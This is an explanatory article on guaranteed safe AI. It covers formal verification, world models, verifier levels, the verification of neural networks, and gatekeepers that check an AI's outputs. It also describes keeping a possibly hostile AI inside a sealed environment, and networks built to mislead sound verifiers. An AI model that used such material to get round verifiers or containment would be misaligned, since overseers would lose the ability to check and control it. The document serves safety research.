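# How strong a guarantee? Disagreements among proponents of guaranteed safe AI

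## The 2024 coalition and the parts of a safety guarantee

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, comparable to those engineers provide for bridges or aircraft. The name dates from May 2024, when seventeen researchers brought several separate plans together under it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper defines GS AI by three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

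The approach grows out of formal verification, a branch of computer science in which researchers prove mathematically that a program or circuit does what its designers require. A two-line program is enough to show most of the strengths and weaknesses of such proofs.

### A proof about one small program

A program that computes the absolute value of a whole number n returns −n if n is below zero and n otherwise. A programmer who wants to be sure that the result is never negative can test 3, −7 and 0, but each test checks only one input. A 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can still test one by one, but a program that takes two such numbers has more than 18 billion billion possible combinations.

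A proof that the result is never negative has two cases. If n is below zero, the program returns −n, which is above zero. If n is zero or more, the program returns it unchanged. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, does this reasoning automatically. The programmer writes the required property beside the code as a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the program returns, and Dafny will not compile the code until it has found a proof.

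The proof shows only that the code satisfies its specification, which may be too weak. The introductory guide to Dafny replaces the two lines with one that returns 0 for every n. This is useless as an absolute value function, but it satisfies the postcondition because 0 is not negative. Adding the requirement that the result equal either n or −n leaves the absolute value as the only valid result. People still have to judge whether the specification captures what they wanted.

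Proofs also rest on assumptions. Another program in the guide takes two numbers, x and y, and returns x + y under the name "more" and x − y under the name "less". Dafny rejects the claim that "less" is below x and "more" above it, because y could be zero or negative. The proof succeeds once the programmer adds a precondition that y is positive, but Dafny must then prove that y is positive wherever other code calls the program. When Dafny checks the calling code, it uses only the program's postcondition. With the weak specification of the absolute value, it cannot prove that the absolute value of 3 is 3, only that it is not negative. Proofs about small parts combine into a proof about a large program because each part can assume what has been proved about the others.

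Some assumptions go unstated. The proof about the absolute value treats n as a mathematical integer of unlimited size. Java's ordinary integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest of them has no positive counterpart. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change request for the Java language, explains that Java's absolute-value function returns that number unchanged, so the result is negative. The developers approved a second version of the function that stops with an error on that input.

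A better-known program failed through the same gap. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct, and then tested, in a textbook of the 1980s. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding one half and repeating. The program computed the middle as (low + high) / 2, and when the sum exceeds the largest integer the machine can hold, it wraps round to a negative number and the search fails. This requires a list of roughly a billion entries. Hardly anyone could imagine such a list when Bentley wrote, but they were common at Google by 2006, so an assumption that had been harmless when he made it no longer held. Bloch concluded that programmers have to test programs as well as prove them correct, though he conceded that testing every input is seldom feasible. One of the fixes the article recommended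 later had to be corrected.

### Sound, complete and checkable

A verifier can make two kinds of error. It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. No automatic tool that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for all programs. Torlak (2015) explains this limit in *Static Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides, using Rice's theorem from the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no general automatic method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. Builders of such tools therefore have to choose what to give up. An analyser that flags every program is sound and one that flags none is complete, but neither is useful. Where safety is at stake, builders usually keep soundness and accept false alarms, because missing a real fault can do much more harm than the extra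 work of checking a false alarm.

One of Torlak's examples shows where the false alarms come from. A simple analyser tracks only the signs of variables, not their values. Given a program that adds 5 and −3 and later divides 10 by the result, it warns of a division by zero, because a positive number plus a negative one could be zero. The actual sum is 2, so the program is harmless. The analyser uses a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Astrée, a sound analyser that took many person-years to build, applies the same principle, and engineers used it to prove that Airbus flight-control software contains no run-time errors. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for the same caution in AI. They say a world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where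 feasible, allow too much rather than too little.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test suite for tools that verify neural networks, starts from the observation that a method can be sound in theory but have an unsound implementation. Such errors are hard to catch because, if one tool reports success and no other tool can find a counterexample, nobody can readily tell whether the result is correct.

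The standard remedy is to separate finding a proof from checking it. The verifier, which may be huge, produces a proof certificate, which is evidence for the guarantee that others can check without trusting the verifier. A proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts only valid proofs, then checks the certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of code, and compare the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. This separation is important to GS AI because its proponents expect AI systems to do most of the proving.

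A proof checker does not, however, address mismatches between the object in the proof and the object in use. Bentley's overflow was an accidental mismatch of this kind, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes neural networks built to exploit one deliberately. The verifier analyses an idealised network that calculates with full precision, but the deployed network runs on real hardware and can behave differently. These networks provably mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers who built them.

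### From programs to AI systems

The specification for the absolute value function only had to relate output to input, but harm usually depends on what happens after the output. An AI system that drives a car outputs a steering angle, and whether that angle is dangerous depends on where the pedestrians are. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore distinguish specifications over inputs and outputs from specifications over inputs and outcomes. A verifier needs a world model for the second kind.

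An appendix to their paper states this formally. A policy, π, maps the history of observations and actions to an action, possibly a random one. A world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the designers may be unable to defend any single probability for some things, such as what a person will do next. The safety specification, ψ, assigns each pair of policy and world model a number, ψ(π, m), between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result falls within a permissible range.

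The quantity that the verifier calculates depends on the world model m. If m is wrong about the road, the car may hit someone even if the verifier calculates correctly.

In these terms, the absolute-value program is the policy, its postcondition is the specification, Dafny is the verifier, and the theory of unlimited integers is the world model. The paper treats software similarly. In one example, an AI system translates code from one programming language into another, and the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. For a self-driving car, the world model includes other road users, the weather, and the passengers' preferences. The definition covers both cases, though correctly listing a few assumptions about inputs is a very different task from accurately modelling human behaviour in traffic.

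The definition also allows several kinds of answer from the verifier. One is a proof that the system always meets the specification. Another is a sound bound, a figure that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, provably does not exceed. A third is an asymptotic guarantee, under which an estimate becomes correct as data or computation grows without limit but need not be correct for any finite amount. The authors rank these by strength but count them all as guarantees.

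### How the coalition formed

In November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Four researchers who later co-wrote the paper say in its acknowledgements that the summit made them aware of how similar their agendas were, and that this was a key cause of the paper. They were David Dalrymple, who works under the name davidad at ARIA, a British government research agency; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the project's two coordinators, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, similarly recalled that senior researchers had arrived more or less independently at one framework, and that a series of workshops followed to work out where they agreed and disagreed.

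The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues came out on 9 May 2024. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse of Oxford led the drafting. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were core authors, along with Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley, Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research and Christian Szegedy of x.AI, and nine others contributed. Ammann, in The Cognitive Revolution, thought many of them shared a wish for higher standards of evidence than testing alone can meet. The paper's main comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

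Dalrymple and colleagues list seven earlier agendas as central examples of the family. It is an uneven list:

- Szegedy (2020) proposes to train machines that translate ordinary mathematics into formal language and prove it. That would yield a far better prover, but no world model.
- Wing (2021), an article on trustworthy AI by Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.
- Seshia and colleagues (2022) set out fifteen principles for extending verification to systems with learned components.
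- Russell (2022), under the title of provably beneficial AI, is mainly about the specification: the machine should serve human preferences that it does not know in advance and has to learn from people.
- Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), Dalrymple (2024) and Bengio (2024) each sketch a fuller route to a guarantee, and the three routes differ.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says its three-part design is not new, and traces it back as far as a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. The paper set out to identify a convergence. Proponents had converged on the architecture, but Ammann spoke of "differing views" on how to build it.

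### Four camps

Four kinds of guarantee recur in the paper. The paper does not divide its authors into groups, but names for the advocates of each kind are useful.

The *world-model camp* wants experts, with AI assistance, to write an explicit model of a domain in a form that people can audit. An AI system would then act in that domain only on policies verified against the model. The camp's main advocate is Dalrymple, whose programme at ARIA took up the idea.

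The *hardware camp* relies on proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and on secure chips that check the proof before running the software. Its main advocates, Tegmark and Omohundro, want a hierarchy of provably compliant parts that reaches down to the physics of sensors and processors.

The *Bayesian camp*, led by Bengio, wants a machine to weigh many theories of the world by how well they explain the data, then use all of them to calculate the probability that an action will cause harm. The exact calculation is intractable, but Bengio expects large neural networks to approximate it.

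The *component camp* wants to prove narrower claims sooner, by verifying ordinary software and other finished products one at a time, before people use them. It has no single founder. Seshia and Szegedy work on methods it needs, and Ammann and Goldhaber argued in The Cognitive Revolution for early applications in computer security.

One person can belong to several camps. Tegmark and Omohundro propose the most ambitious world models in the paper, those derived from the laws of physics. They also propose replacing neural networks with verified conventional software wherever possible, which is component work.

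Dalrymple and colleagues describe the different approaches as "a portfolio of complementary R&D efforts". In the introduction this refers to the approaches within GS AI, while in the conclusion it seems to include testing and interpretability research too. The phrase can also be read in two ways. A portfolio may just be several approaches pursued at once in the hope that one succeeds, which requires only that the camps not interfere with one another. "Complementary" implies the stronger claim that one camp's guarantee can serve as an assumption in another's proof, just as a program's proof can rely on the postcondition of a smaller program it calls. The value of the coalition's common label depends on whether the four kinds of guarantee fit together in this stronger sense or only share a name.

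## How the coalition ranks guarantees, from tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models on a scale from level 0 to 5, safety specifications from 0 to 7, and verifiers from 0 to 10. A higher level gives more safety if reached, but is usually harder to reach. Ammann, in The Cognitive Revolution, called this trade-off inherent to all three scales. The camps disagree about how to settle it, especially over levels 6 to 10 of the verifier scale, where the guarantees change from long-run promises to proofs.

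### World models, levels 0 to 5

A car approaching a bend in the rain can illustrate the six levels. At level 0 the designers supply no explicit world model, and the software's assumptions about wet roads are implicit in its training data. Ammann said such systems have a world model somewhere, but nobody knows what it is, so nobody knows how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. At level 1 the designers train a separate simulator that predicts whether the car will skid. They can use it to predict what would happen at a lower speed, but they cannot see how it produces the prediction.

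At level 2, machine learning produces models with explicit causes and probabilities, such as how much rain reduces a tyre's grip. People test the learned system by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept. At level 3, experts audit the models in full. Ammann pictured a model made of separate parts, with a different expert checking each one. For example, a tyre engineer could approve the part about grip without knowing anything about pedestrians.

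Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that it allows for everything the laws allow. Ammann associated this level with Tegmark and Omohundro, and thought it might be feasible for hardware components, including tamper-proof ones. Level 5 again has no specific world model, but its guarantee must hold in every possible world, as a theorem of arithmetic does. No useful statement about a car on a wet road meets that standard, because in some possible worlds tyres have no grip.

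Builders can mix levels within one model. Ammann advised being as rigorous as possible where rigour is feasible and allowing for more uncertainty elsewhere. Goldhaber used an example from biology to show how uncertainty weakens guarantees. A world model built from what he remembered of his ninth-grade science classes would leave so much uncertain that it would support only very weak guarantees. Such a model is of little use but harmless. A crude model that leaves out its own uncertainty is far more dangerous, because a verifier can then derive a strong guarantee that is false.

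### Specifications, levels 0 to 7

The specification scale runs from no specification to level 7, a complete encoding of what people want in every context. Most practical proposals specify much less. An operator who wants an AI system to keep a power grid within its voltage limits does not need to formalise the rest of human values.

Even modest specifications are hard to complete. Goldhaber's example was a rule that a car must not cross a double yellow line. The rule is right nearly all the time, but a driver should break it to avoid a person in the road. That exception then needs a further condition about oncoming traffic. Somebody also has to set a threshold for the acceptable probability of a violation. Ammann wanted society to decide both the rule and the threshold openly, rather than have a single research team judge its own system safe enough.

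The specification also depends on the world model, because designers normally write it in the world model's terms. They cannot forbid a car from hitting a pedestrian if the model contains only lanes and vehicles. A team that wants a richer specification must first build a richer world model.

### What tests leave out

The verifier scale begins with no verification, and its lower levels consist of testing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind his ARIA programme, Dalrymple (2024) argued for stronger guarantees than testing can give. In a standard evaluation, testers put a finite set of questions to a model, sample its answers, and approve it if the share of unsafe answers stays below a chosen percentage. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke unsafe outputs, and the developer releases the model if they find none. Both methods can reveal faults, but Dalrymple argued that when they find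 none, developers still learn very little about how the model would answer untested questions, or about what happens when users build it into larger programs that call it repeatedly.

He preferred a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every plausible starting condition in an infinite family. Such a guarantee bounds the worst case instead of the average. Suppose a grid controller faces 1,000 equally likely weather patterns and always fails in exactly one of them. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, and 100 randomly chosen tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. A guarantee that covers each pattern separately would have to allow for a 100 per cent failure rate in the bad one, which would make the fault obvious.

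### Verifier levels 6 to 10

From level 6 upwards, the verifier comes with a mathematical result about its accuracy. The levels differ in what that result guarantees and when.

Suppose a machine has to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, and two theories fit the data equally well. Under the safe theory the action never causes harm, and under the dangerous theory it always does, so the right answer is one half. A realistic problem involves too many theories to list, so the machine moves among them at random, following a rule that makes its long-run time on each theory proportional to that theory's probability. Statisticians call this method Markov chain Monte Carlo. Suppose also that the two theories are so different that the machine has only a one-in-a-billion chance of moving between them at each step.

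*Level 6* offers an asymptotic guarantee. With enough steps, the machine divides its time equally between the theories and its estimate settles at one half. But after a million steps, a machine that started on the safe theory has about one chance in a thousand of having left it. In the other 999 cases, it reports that the probability of harm is zero. The guarantee still holds because it doesn't cover the first million steps. This is especially awkward for the Bayesian camp. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio listed confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things people cannot risk from a superintelligent AI.

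*Level 7* is also asymptotic, but adds adversarial training, in which part of the system looks for cases where the rest goes wrong. In the example, the adversary would search for a theory under which the action causes harm. It might well find the dangerous theory within a million steps, which would greatly improve the estimate. But nobody has proved that it will, and if it finds nothing, the danger could be either absent or well hidden.

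*Level 8* adds a bound on the error after a finite time. If the designers know the one-in-a-billion figure, they can calculate that after *t* steps the chance of finding the machine on the dangerous theory differs from one half by

½ × (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)^*t*.

The difference falls to one percentage point after about two billion steps, so the designers know how much computation they need and that they shouldn't trust an answer based on a million steps. In a realistic problem, however, they seldom know the equivalent of the one-in-a-billion figure.

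At *Level 9*, the verifier must prove a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, but the bound need not be close to the exact value. If the verifier can show only that the safe theory deserves a weight of at least 0.4, it reports that the probability of harm is at most 0.6. The correct value is one half, so the bound is imprecise but errs on the safe side.

*Level 10* requires a proof short enough for people to read, such as the two-case proof about the absolute value function. A proof checker can already confirm that a level 9 proof contains no faulty step, so readability adds little protection against errors of logic. It helps mainly because a reader who follows the argument may notice a strange assumption or a missing requirement that the checker would not detect.

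The largest gap in this part of the scale lies between levels 7 and 8. Adding a proven margin of error to an estimate gives a ceiling. In the example, 0.50 with a margin of 0.01 gives 0.51. An asymptotic estimate, however good, has no margin to add and so doesn't provide a ceiling.

### Where guaranteed safety begins

In the abstract of their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues describe the core feature of GS AI as "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Their definition is looser, since it accepts asymptotic guarantees. A footnote to the formal version in the appendix even allows a verifier that never terminates. That makes sense if the verifier keeps issuing better estimates, but someone has to choose when to read an estimate and compare it with the permissible range. In the example of the two theories, a user who reads it after a million steps will almost certainly see a zero and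 approve the action.

The section on verifiers is stricter, stating that for strong guarantees "we need a verifier at Level 8, 9, or 10". The figures accompanying the scales do not show at which level GS AI begins, because they colour named approaches green, yellow or red but not the levels themselves.

The two passages are consistent, because the definition sets which projects belong to the family, while the section on verifiers describes what a project must achieve for its guarantee to be strong. But on this reading, a system can be "guaranteed safe" in the coalition's sense without a strong guarantee, and a reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether a figure is a proven ceiling or an estimate that will eventually be right. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, describes verifying that outputs meet the specification "within certain bounds",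 which leaves the same question open.

The ambiguity soon affected a funding decision. The machine-learning part of ARIA's programme had aimed at sound bounds, which belong to level 9. In an August 2024 revision, Dalrymple widened the aim to include "estimates with merely asymptotic correctness guarantees if they incorporate adversarial training", and gave the new range as levels 7 to 9. He did this because he had added an objective for AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities relative to a world model, such as the probability of a blackout given a proposed schedule for the power stations. The programme needed that objective to cover every approach he wanted to explore.

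This kind of estimation resembles what the Bayesian camp proposes, so the revision brought the two camps closer. It also put the programme below the threshold that Dalrymple and his co-authors had set for strong guarantees. The condition about adversarial training limits the drop by admitting level 7 but excluding level 6, where a rare danger can go unnoticed because nothing searches for it.

The revision fits less easily with the rest of the thesis. Dalrymple's central device is a gatekeeper, a layer that lets an AI system's output take effect only if a proof of its safety has been verified. He still described the gatekeeper's primary requirement as proving that the system satisfies its specification, for example an upper limit on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences. A level 7 estimate gives the gatekeeper nothing suitable to check, because a proof checker can confirm that the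 estimation method converges but not that the current estimate is close to the true value.

### A proof over a million steps

Even a level 10 proof applies only to the world model. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much of the guarantee carries over to the real world. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps gives a real-world confidence of

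(1 − ε)^*n*.

Over a million steps, the result is about 0.37 if ε is one in a million and about 0.999 if ε is one in a billion.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. If the proof that it is safe relies on a model that errs once in a million steps, the model would more likely than not have erred by then, and even a flawless proof would no longer guarantee safety. With a model a thousand times more accurate, the probability of an error would take about three years to reach the same level.

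The formula assumes that the chance of error at each step stays at or below ε regardless of how the earlier steps went. Designers often know less. If they know only that each step, taken by itself, has at most a chance ε of error, they can claim a confidence of no more than 1 − *n*ε. This is still 0.999 in the better case but zero in the worse case.

There is also reason to expect more frequent errors in use, because an AI system that searches for the plan with the best score in the model will tend to find plans that exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the model overestimates the grip of wet tyres, the fastest route that counts as safe in the model is likely to depend on grip that the tyres do not have. An error rate that engineers measured under ordinary driving would then be too low for the plans the system chooses.

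Ammann described a partial remedy on The Cognitive Revolution, though she noted that not all the authors emphasize it equally. A runtime monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative backup system when they diverge. Under the formula, raising the confidence over a million steps from 0.37 to 0.999 requires cutting the rate of harmful errors from one in a million to one in a billion. The monitor therefore has to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors, early enough for the backup to prevent the harm. That may be feasible for a voltage that drifts over several minutes, but it is much less likely for a skid.

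### The four camps on the three scales

Placing the camps on the scales shows how differently they distribute their effort. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss individual proposals, not camps, so the positions below are inferred from what each camp's main proposals require. Specifications have descriptions instead of level numbers because they vary more with the application than with the camp.

| Camp | World model | Specification | Verifier |
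|---|---|---|---|
| World-model camp | Level 3: explicit models that experts audit | Formal limits for one domain, such as a power grid | Level 9; at ARIA, levels 7 to 9 from August 2024 |
| Hardware camp | Level 4: models derived from physics | Stated rules for chips and the code they run | Level 9: proofs that a machine checks |
| Bayesian camp | Level 2: many learned theories, weighted by evidence | A defined harm and a limit on its probability | Level 6 or 7; level 8 if the speed of convergence is known |
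| Component camp | Level 3 in kind, but covering little beyond a program, its inputs and its attackers | Correct behaviour of one artefact | Level 9; level 10 for very small programs |

Adding up the levels in each row would be a mistake. A system that has passed verification can still cause harm in three ways: it can violate the specification within the model, the world can depart from the model, or the specification can omit the harm. The total probability of harm is at most the sum of these three probabilities.

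Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation within the model is at most one in a million. The chance that the model fails at some point during the period is one in a thousand, and the designers think there is a 5 per cent chance that they have overlooked a harm that will occur. These chances add up to about 5.1 per cent. Replacing the verifier's bound with a perfect proof of zero violations would leave the sum at about 5.1 per cent, while halving the chance of an oversight in the specification would cut it to 2.6 per cent. Further work on the verifier would therefore barely reduce the sum, even though the verifier's figure is the only one that comes with a proof.

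An excellent world model cannot make up for a weak verifier either. If engineers ran 1,000 random journeys in a perfect simulator of a car without a crash, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the car crashes on fewer than about 3 journeys in 1,000. That risk would be too high for commuters, and a better simulator would not lower the bound. The engineers would need many more runs or a proof.

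The same arithmetic limits how the camps can combine their guarantees. If a Bayesian estimator runs on a chip that the hardware camp has verified, the proof about the chip supports the claim that the estimator runs without modification, but the estimate itself remains asymptotic. It is harder to use an estimate to support a proof. If a level 9 proof assumes that some event has a probability of at most one in a thousand, that bound must itself be proven. If the bound is instead an estimate from level 6 or 7, the conclusion can be wrong by an unknown amount even when every later step of the proof is valid.

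## What is verified: the AI, its decisions or the things it makes

Suppose the operator of a power grid wants an AI system to schedule its power stations, and wants proof that no schedule will overload a line. Researchers could try to prove this about the neural network itself, for every forecast it might receive. A gatekeeper could instead verify each decision, in this case a schedule, before the power stations follow it. Or the AI system could write a scheduling program, which engineers verify once and then run without the AI. Such a program is an artefact, a finished product of an AI system that people can check before use.

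The name "guaranteed safe AI" suggests a proof about the network. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open what the proof must be about. In their abstract, they describe a certificate that "the AI satisfies the safety specification", but their definition also allows a proof about the AI's output. Leading proponents have since concentrated on verifying the AI's decisions and the things it makes, largely because proofs about networks are so hard to scale.

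### Interval bounds on a tiny network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute

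h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

and its output is h₁ + h₂. If the output is a steering correction in degrees, engineers might want proof that it never exceeds 3.

Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single values. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so the output lies between 0 and 4. This range is sound, but too wide to prove the limit of 3. The true maximum is 2. The interval calculation overestimates it because it treats the two neurons as independent and so allows both to equal 2 at once, which is impossible because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1.

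Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain this loss with a similar example and describe two remedies. One is to bound each neuron by a linear function of the original inputs. When the sum *s* entering a ReLU lies between −2 and 2, the result never exceeds *s*/2 + 1. The output of the example is therefore at most

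(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, and since x₁ is at most 1, the output never exceeds 3.

The other remedy, branch and bound, divides the problem into cases. When x₂ lies between 0 and 1, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 1. When x₂ lies between −1 and 0, the two bounds swap. With this split, plain intervals also give the bound of 3, and cutting the range of x₂ into four pieces lowers it to 2.5. A verifier can also split on whether each neuron's sum is positive or negative, which eventually settles any such question about a ReLU network. But 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰). Good tools avoid checking most of them, but nobody knows a method that always does, because the general problem is NP-complete.

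### How large a network researchers can verify

An annual competition shows the scale these methods have reached. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks with up to 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion, over a thousand times as many.

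Parameter counts make the field look more advanced than it is, because the difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary and on what the verifier has to prove. Some of the competition's networks with more than 60 million parameters have only two or five varying inputs. The test set for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, has networks of just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers cut the number of layers and other parts because transformers are so hard to verify. The property to be proved is also modest. For a chosen image, changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale must not alter the label. Such a proof covers only that image and very slightly altered versions of it.

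The competition's rules require a counterexample from a tool that reports a violation but don't require a proof certificate from one that reports success. Second place in 2026 went to a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Without a certificate, a network's owner has little reason to trust such a program.

Language adds another difficulty, which is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every one. Proofs over many texts therefore have to exploit structure, either in the set of texts or inside the model. Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) use the model's structure in *Provably Overwhelming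 Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*. Their algorithm can prove that a given string "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that the output stays the same whatever text follows, up to a set length. They tested it on a single-layer transformer.

Even a complete proof about a language model's answers would cover outputs, not outcomes.

### Compact proofs

Another line of research tries to reduce the computation that proofs require by first working out how a network performs its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent across the models, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

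The researchers studied the weights and found that the models give exponentially more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. They then proved that a model which is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three distinct numbers each, must also be right on the more varied sequences related to them. Checking only the simple sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent on average. A proof that relies on more of the explanation of how the models work takes about a sixteenth as many operations, but guarantees an accuracy of only about 70 per cent.

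These are weak safety figures. The models fail on 0.08 per cent of sequences, while the 95.3 per cent proof allows for failures on 4.7 per cent, almost sixty times as many. The gap comes from the parts of the network that the researchers could not explain. For the proof to hold, they had to assume that these parts combine in the worst possible way, although in practice their effects may largely cancel out. Gross and colleagues call this compounding of unexplained errors a key obstacle to the method.

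The method's theorem holds for any model of the same design, so a poor explanation makes the bound looser but never false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks.

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate them, in principle, with a crosscoder. This is an auxiliary network that redescribes the activity in many layers of a model as one list of features. The proof tracks the error in this description from layer to layer. Each layer can multiply the incoming error by some factor and then add its own. If the factor is 3 and every layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 295, however small the actual error is. On a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave informative bounds within individual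 layers but not for the whole model.

Proponents of GS AI largely accept these limits. In January 2025 Ammann replied to a critic who had called the weights of large models intractable to reason about. She mostly agreed, but considered the point irrelevant because GS AI does not seek guarantees about large AI models. She added that a world model might contain small neural networks, but none close to the size of the models that worry safety researchers. In response to her, Omohundro doubted that interval methods and similar techniques would ever be practical for transformers, and said this was why his work with Tegmark and the 2024 coalition focuses on gatekeepers.

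Their answer meets the objection, but the word "guaranteed" now applies only to what passes the check. If nobody has proved anything about the AI system itself, engineers have to plan for the possibility that it is hostile.

### Moving a network's knowledge into code

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed using the most powerful networks to discover new algorithms rather than deploying them. People would then have AI systems turn the discoveries into ordinary software with a proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark said that if Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and would then verify that code, rather than put him on board to steer.

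According to Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system can write the program directly, or an automated tool can extract an algorithm from a trained network's weights. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested a tool of the second kind, which turns simple algorithms that networks have learned into Python code. They called it "a modest first step".

Either way, the proof is about the program. Nobody has to show that the program matches the network it came from, so it doesn't matter how large or opaque the network is. It is unclear how much of the network's knowledge the program will contain. Tegmark conjectures that the share that can be extracted grows with intelligence. Cats cannot write code, for example, while people can write down a modest part of what they know. As evidence of progress, he cited the rising success rates of AI systems at producing verified code.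 But those tests measure how well AI systems can write programs and prove them correct from a formal specification that someone else has written, not how much of their own knowledge they can export.

Even if the conjecture is right, the amount of knowledge that cannot be extracted from a network can still grow. If a network's knowledge increases a hundredfold while the extractable share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the part that cannot be extracted becomes more than fifty times as large. That makes it more tempting to deploy the network itself.

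It is also unclear whether distillation belongs to GS AI. The 2024 paper lists Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal among the family's central examples, and its section on verifiers recommends distilling networks into verifiable code. Yet its discussion section treats a very similar idea as an alternative to GS AI, in which researchers extract an interpretable policy from a black-box system and prove it safe directly, without a separate world model. It suggests that a world model will often be easier to build than an interpretable policy. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

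The two passages are consistent if distilled code counts as GS AI only when someone verifies it against a separate world model. A steering program distilled from a network would then still have to be verified against a model of the road. Distillation would remove the network from the proof, but someone would still have to build the world model, which is the hardest task for the world-model camp.

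### Checking decisions before they take effect

With a gatekeeper, developers can keep the network and don't need to verify its inner workings. In the power grid example, the AI system submits tomorrow's schedule with a proof that no line overloads in the operator's model of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues describe their framework as agnostic about how developers produced the AI, because the gatekeeper's decision depends only on the output, the world model and the specification.

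Every decision then needs its own proof, in time to act on it. That is realistic for a daily schedule but much harder for a car that adjusts its steering ten times a second. Designers can instead verify a policy, which specifies in advance how the system will respond to every situation in the model. But if the policy is a neural network, all the difficulties of verifying networks return.

One test set in the 2026 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, shows this on a very small scale. Tools have to prove that a neural controller with 275 parameters keeps a small drone stable within a certain region. To keep the mathematics simple, the controller's designers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with another small network trained to approximate them, so a successful proof applies only to that approximation.

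Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a compromise between checking single decisions and checking a policy for all time. The verifier would approve a system for a limited period, after which the system would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier had renewed the approval. A shorter period makes the proof easier but leaves less time to find the next one.

### Artefacts made inside a container

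Dalrymple has come to emphasise verifying the things an AI makes. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he compared unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous in itself but useful inside an engineered containment vessel. He said the idea was never to prove that an AI is safe. Instead, the AI works in a sealed software environment, where it produces an artefact and proves that the artefact meets certain criteria. People then take the artefact out and deploy it, while the AI stays inside.

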